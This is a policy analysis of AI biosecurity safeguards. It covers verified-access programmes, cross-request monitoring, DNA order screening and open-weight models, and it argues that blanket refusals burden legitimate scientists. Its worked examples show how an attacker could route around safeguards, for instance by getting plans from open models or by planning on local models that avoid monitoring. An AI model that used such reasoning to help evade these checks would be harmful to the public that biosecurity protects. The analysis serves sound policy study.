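Full-chain coverage is hardest to justify at the first stage of a cyberattack. Defenders often start their work by surveying public systems and looking for known flaws, and attackers have plenty of other tools for doing the same. Blocking all such requests would therefore hinder defenders more than attackers. Covering every stage is much easier to justify for requests with a clearly harmful purpose, such as building ransomware or hiding stolen data, because defenders seldom need that help at any stage.

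## Can verified access and controls outside the model settle the dispute?

Safeguards do much of their harm to science by applying the same filter to every user. A developer that verifies who its users are can refuse unverified users at every stage and still help scientists. A developer that tracks a user's requests over time can answer some early questions while still considering whether they might be part of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order run other checks outside the model. All of these measures reduce the downsides of covering more stages, though they help more at some stages than at others.

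### How trusted access works

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again one model with different levels of safeguards, and Mythos is still available only through trusted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, on the next version, says that biologists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program and, if approved, use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* refers to "adjusted safeguards", so approval loosens the filters but doesn't remove them.

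Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much approved users gain. On a set of research tasks done at a computer, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. For designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but none for Fable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same protein task with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. Opus models answer Fable's flagged questions because they are supposed to be less dangerous. The Opus 5.5 result shows that a developer has to keep checking whether its fallback model is still weak enough, although one protein test doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is as dangerous as Mythos 5.1.

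OpenAI has two access programmes. The first launched in April 2026 and offered a specialised model to approved business customers in the US (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists experiment planning and laboratory troubleshooting among the model's uses. OpenAI's 2025 policy described help with troubleshooting as too risky for the general public. The second programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

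| Programme | Who can get in | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | For Mythos, records kept for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, biology research | Vetted organisations | Ordinary models for approved uses, including vaccine work and supervised teaching | Customer reports misuse within 24 hours |
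| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | An older Rosalind model for reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments | Stricter monitoring than Research |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | The newest Rosalind model, for frontier biology | Internal use only |

Applicants for Rosalind pass a government ID check and give OpenAI basic information about their business. They must also show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have controls against misuse, and that only approved staff will use the model. Approval doesn't cover products sold to others, and OpenAI's ban on helping to create biological weapons still applies.

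OpenAI divides its Rosalind tiers by the kind of scientific work rather than by the stages of an attack, but the Discovery tier mostly covers the reading, analysis and planning that come early in a project. OpenAI answers those requests with an older model and monitors the users more closely, a compromise between refusing early-stage help and giving it freely.

### Verification helps more at the laboratory stage

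If safeguards covered every stage of an attack, trusted access would spare only some of the legitimate users they block. A developer could deny planning help to the public without hindering professionals, but students, journalists, novelists and policy researchers also ask how scientists choose between projects or why past weapons programmes failed, and few of them could pass a check designed for laboratories. People who want help with a failed experiment are easier to verify, because they usually have a laboratory and often an employer who can vouch for them.

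Suppose that a filter on planning and a filter on hands-on work each block 1,000 legitimate requests for every attacker they stop, and that vetted users send 20% of the blocked planning requests and 80% of the blocked hands-on requests. Exempting those users cuts the legitimate requests blocked per attacker to 800 for planning and 200 for hands-on work. In the earlier worked example, stopping a planning request was worth about a fifth as much as stopping a hands-on one. For the same benefit, the planning filter therefore blocks about five times as many legitimate requests as the hands-on filter without the exemption and about 20 times as many with it, even though the exemption reduces the number that each filter blocks.

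The shares are invented, and for some early-stage questions they are probably reversed. OpenAI says Rosalind is currently most valuable for early discovery and for generating hypotheses, so professional biologists do want help with ideas. Verification can exempt them from a filter on detailed questions, such as those about molecular design. It helps much less with general questions about plans, which people ask for many reasons. A developer would do better to handle those by narrowing the topic.

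### Who is left out

Researchers outside the United States have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI's academic plan for Rosalind, which includes free seats, accepts only laboratories at US universities. A laboratory elsewhere needs a business agreement, either its own or its university's. CFOtech reports that qualified organisations without OpenAI's Enterprise plan can use a workspace that OpenAI manages. Access can also depend on the US government. After the export-control order that took Mythos 5 offline in June, Anthropic announced that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations.

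Students usually depend on someone senior for access. Under OpenAI's academic plan, the head of the laboratory or a designated lead has to apply, and approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of the university. Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists, announced in *Expanding support for scientists*, also requires the applicant to be a principal investigator (the scientist who runs a research group) or equivalent. A doctoral student whose supervisor distrusts AI or never applies has to use the public model.

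Some of the conditions suit large organisations best. Customers in OpenAI's general biology programme have to confirm that they have misconduct policies, basic controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. A pharmaceutical company already has these. In a group of four, the person who oversees access may also be the one who uses it most.

A company can vet people who have no large institution behind them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, accepts applications from customers on any paid plan, including individual plans. In a grant programme for rare-disease research, Anthropic also said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for case-by-case exemptions. Such exceptions help only the people who hear about them, and someone has to review each application.

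Vetting also intrudes on users' privacy. When Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users in June 2026, Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the company could store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video of the user and measurements of their face. A scientist can reasonably object to handing these over in order to ask about her own field.

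### Vetted people can be dangerous too

In 2001, letters containing a pathogen killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial. Such a scientist would have a real identity, a respectable employer and a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous biology, so he would pass all the checks described above.

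Insiders also already have laboratory skills, so looser safeguards may help them most with what they lack, which could be planning or knowledge of a neighbouring field of science. Trusted access is therefore weakest against the attackers who are least likely to be held back by laboratory work. Such attackers are rare, but approval removes the safeguards most likely to hinder them.

OpenAI asks employers to help catch staff who misuse their access. Its terms mention separating the duties of staff with special privileges, reviewing access periodically and checking backgrounds where appropriate. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend the account without a refund. These rules give employers good reason to pay attention, but the 24-hour deadline starts only when somebody becomes suspicious. OpenAI also has its own insider-risk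 programme to help protect its models from theft.

Letting in more people makes this problem worse. If each of 15 approved organisations had a 1% chance per year of an employee misusing access or a thief stealing an account, the chance of at least one incident would be about 14%. With 150 organisations it would be about 78%. Small laboratories and foreign institutes can fairly complain about being excluded, but admitting them gives a developer more users to watch, often ones it knows less about.

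### Warning signs in early questions

Monitoring across requests lets a developer answer an ordinary question and reconsider it later, whereas a filter has to allow or block each request immediately. If someone asks about the history of a weapons programme, the developer learns almost nothing about their intent, since thousands of people ask for good reasons. If the same person later asks how to avoid a supplier's checks, the earlier question looks more suspicious.

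Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and there are four kinds of question, each of which 80% of attackers and 5% of other users ask at some point. For every million users, refusing everyone who asks one particular kind turns away about 50,000 innocent users and 0.8 attackers on average. If the developer instead flags for investigation only users who ask all four kinds, it flags about six innocent users and 0.4 attackers, assuming that within each group, asking one kind doesn't change the chance of asking another. This misses more attackers, but the developer investigates about 15 innocent users for each attacker it finds, instead of turning away 62,500.

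Unfortunately, a microbiologist who asks one of these kinds of question is likely to ask the others. If 5,000 of the million users work near dangerous subjects, and one in ten of those asks all four kinds for ordinary research, the system flags another 500 innocent people. That is more than 1,200 for each attacker, and nearly all of them are scientists. Monitoring spares the public but casts suspicion on much the same people whom filters hinder most. Being wrongly flagged can also do more damage than being refused an answer, especially if it leads to a suspended account or a call to an employer.

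A warning at the planning stage leaves time to investigate, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, make something and release it. An outright refusal may cut the investigation short by sending the person elsewhere.

But monitoring can't undo an answer the model has already given. If one good plan gives an attacker most of the help they need, a warning an hour later protects people only if someone acts on it. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for refusing general questions, since each answer gives little help, but a poor one for refusing to provide detailed attack plans.

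How long a company keeps user data also matters. Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It has said that it expects the most serious weapons projects to take weeks or months. A reviewer with 30 days of data would see only the last sixth of a six-month project, unless an earlier flag had led the company to keep more. Keeping data longer would let reviewers see more of a slow attack, but it would also give them access to more of honest customers' unpublished research.

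Anthropic plans to ease this conflict with a system that automatically monitors prompts and answers stored on the customer's own computers, which would keep a drug company's secrets out of Anthropic's storage. How well it works against an insider depends on whether the customer's staff can interfere with the monitoring and who sees the alerts.

Flags are also hard to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had found cases where its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, and that the claim met some scepticism. The words "could have been" could describe either a narrowly missed attack or a legitimate project on an alarming subject. Outsiders can't judge such a claim without seeing the conversations, and publishing those might expose innocent scientists or help attackers.

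### Checking orders for DNA

Synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence the customer sends. Screening means comparing the order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to do both, but screening has largely been voluntary.

Order screening is a safeguard at the acquisition stage, and unlike an AI safeguard, it also works against people who never used AI. In the worked example, the attacker had a 60% chance of acquiring what the plan required. If screening reduced that to 20%, the chance of a successful attack with unrestricted AI help would fall from 2.85% to 0.95%, which is below the attacker's 1.2% chance without AI. A filter on an AI model could not achieve this, because at best it removes the risk that AI adds.

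The 20% figure is invented, and it applies only if the attacker has to buy from a supplier that screens. Someone who already works with the material legitimately doesn't need to order it. Screening also depends on a list of what is dangerous, so it protects best against threats that biologists already know about. As the physical check gets stricter, advice about what to attempt becomes more valuable to an attacker, because a different plan may require different materials. Good screening therefore makes help with general planning less worrying, but it gives developers another reason to restrict help with choosing an agent.

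The best-known estimate of what these measures could achieve together comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on proprietary AI models.

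On those figures, the two measures together remove about 92% of the risk that AI adds. We can't tell from the combined figure how much each contributes, and the specialists weren't choosing between safeguards for different stages. The figure also rests on judgements about an event with hardly any precedents. It matters to this dispute mainly because specialists who took the danger seriously still expected a combination of ordinary measures to remove most of the added risk, without assuming that AI models would refuse to discuss most of biology.

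### When a similar model is free to download

All of the controls on AI models discussed so far work only when the developer runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files are public, can run it without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to refuse less. Estimates of general ability put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap in biology may differ because some developers remove hazardous material from the training data, and because test scores don't measure practical help.

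If open-weight models stay four months behind closed ones, a closed model's refusal withholds only roughly the last four months of progress. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds that leading models' scores on biology tasks keep rising even when refusals count against them. If open-weight models follow the same path, each level of ability that developers now restrict will become freely available within months, unless the makers of open-weight models decide not to release them.

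This weakens some refusals much more than others. The attacker in the earlier example had an 80% chance of succeeding at planning and a 5% chance at hands-on work. A closed model might raise these to 95% and 10%, and an open-weight model to 95% and 7%. The open model helps as much with planning because there was so little left to improve.

If the closed model's developer blocks only planning help, the attacker gets a plan from the open model and asks the closed one about laboratory work. The chance of success remains 2.85%, the same as with no safeguard. If the developer blocks only laboratory help, the attacker must rely on the open model for it, and the chance falls to about 2%. Blocking planning help as well does not lower it further. For this attacker, open-weight models eliminate all the benefit of blocking planning help and about half the benefit of blocking laboratory help.

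The result reverses for the trained biologists who plan badly. They had a 10% chance of succeeding at planning and a 60% chance at hands-on work, and AI didn't change the second figure. If the closed model raises their chance at planning to 40% and the open one raises it to 25%, a planning filter on the closed model reduces their overall chance of success from 7.2% to 4.5%, while a hands-on filter has no effect. Open-weight models weaken a safeguard most at stages where older AI already gives attackers nearly all the help they can use. For specialists, planning may not be one of those stages. In Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates still produced no fully viable plan, so there may be a good deal of planning help left to withhold.

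Waiting for an open model is also harder for an attacker in the laboratory than for one still planning. An attacker who needs one plan can wait four months for an open model that writes it and lose only time. One who gets stuck in the laboratory may have to keep materials, helpers and rented space secret while waiting, although an attacker who expects the problem could wait before starting.

Scientists can download open-weight models too, so these models also reduce the harm that refusals do. A student whose question about research planning is blocked can ask an open model that is four months older and probably get a good answer. The planning filter therefore prevents less misuse, but it also obstructs less legitimate work. A researcher who needs the best available help with molecular design still loses something by using an older model.

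Models that run on a user's own computer weaken monitoring more than they weaken refusal. They send no records to a developer, so an attacker who does all their planning on one gives no early warning. A strict filter on general planning questions could push more people to use them. DNA screening is unaffected, because the supplier sees the order no matter which model helped write it.

Four months can also give defenders a head start if they have access to the restricted models. OpenAI offers Rosalind to projects on disease surveillance, preparedness and medical countermeasures. The UK government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Both companies' contributions include trusted access to their models. The lab will first work on detecting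 biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Four months is very little time to develop a vaccine, but it could be enough to add a newly recognised danger to the lists that DNA suppliers check.
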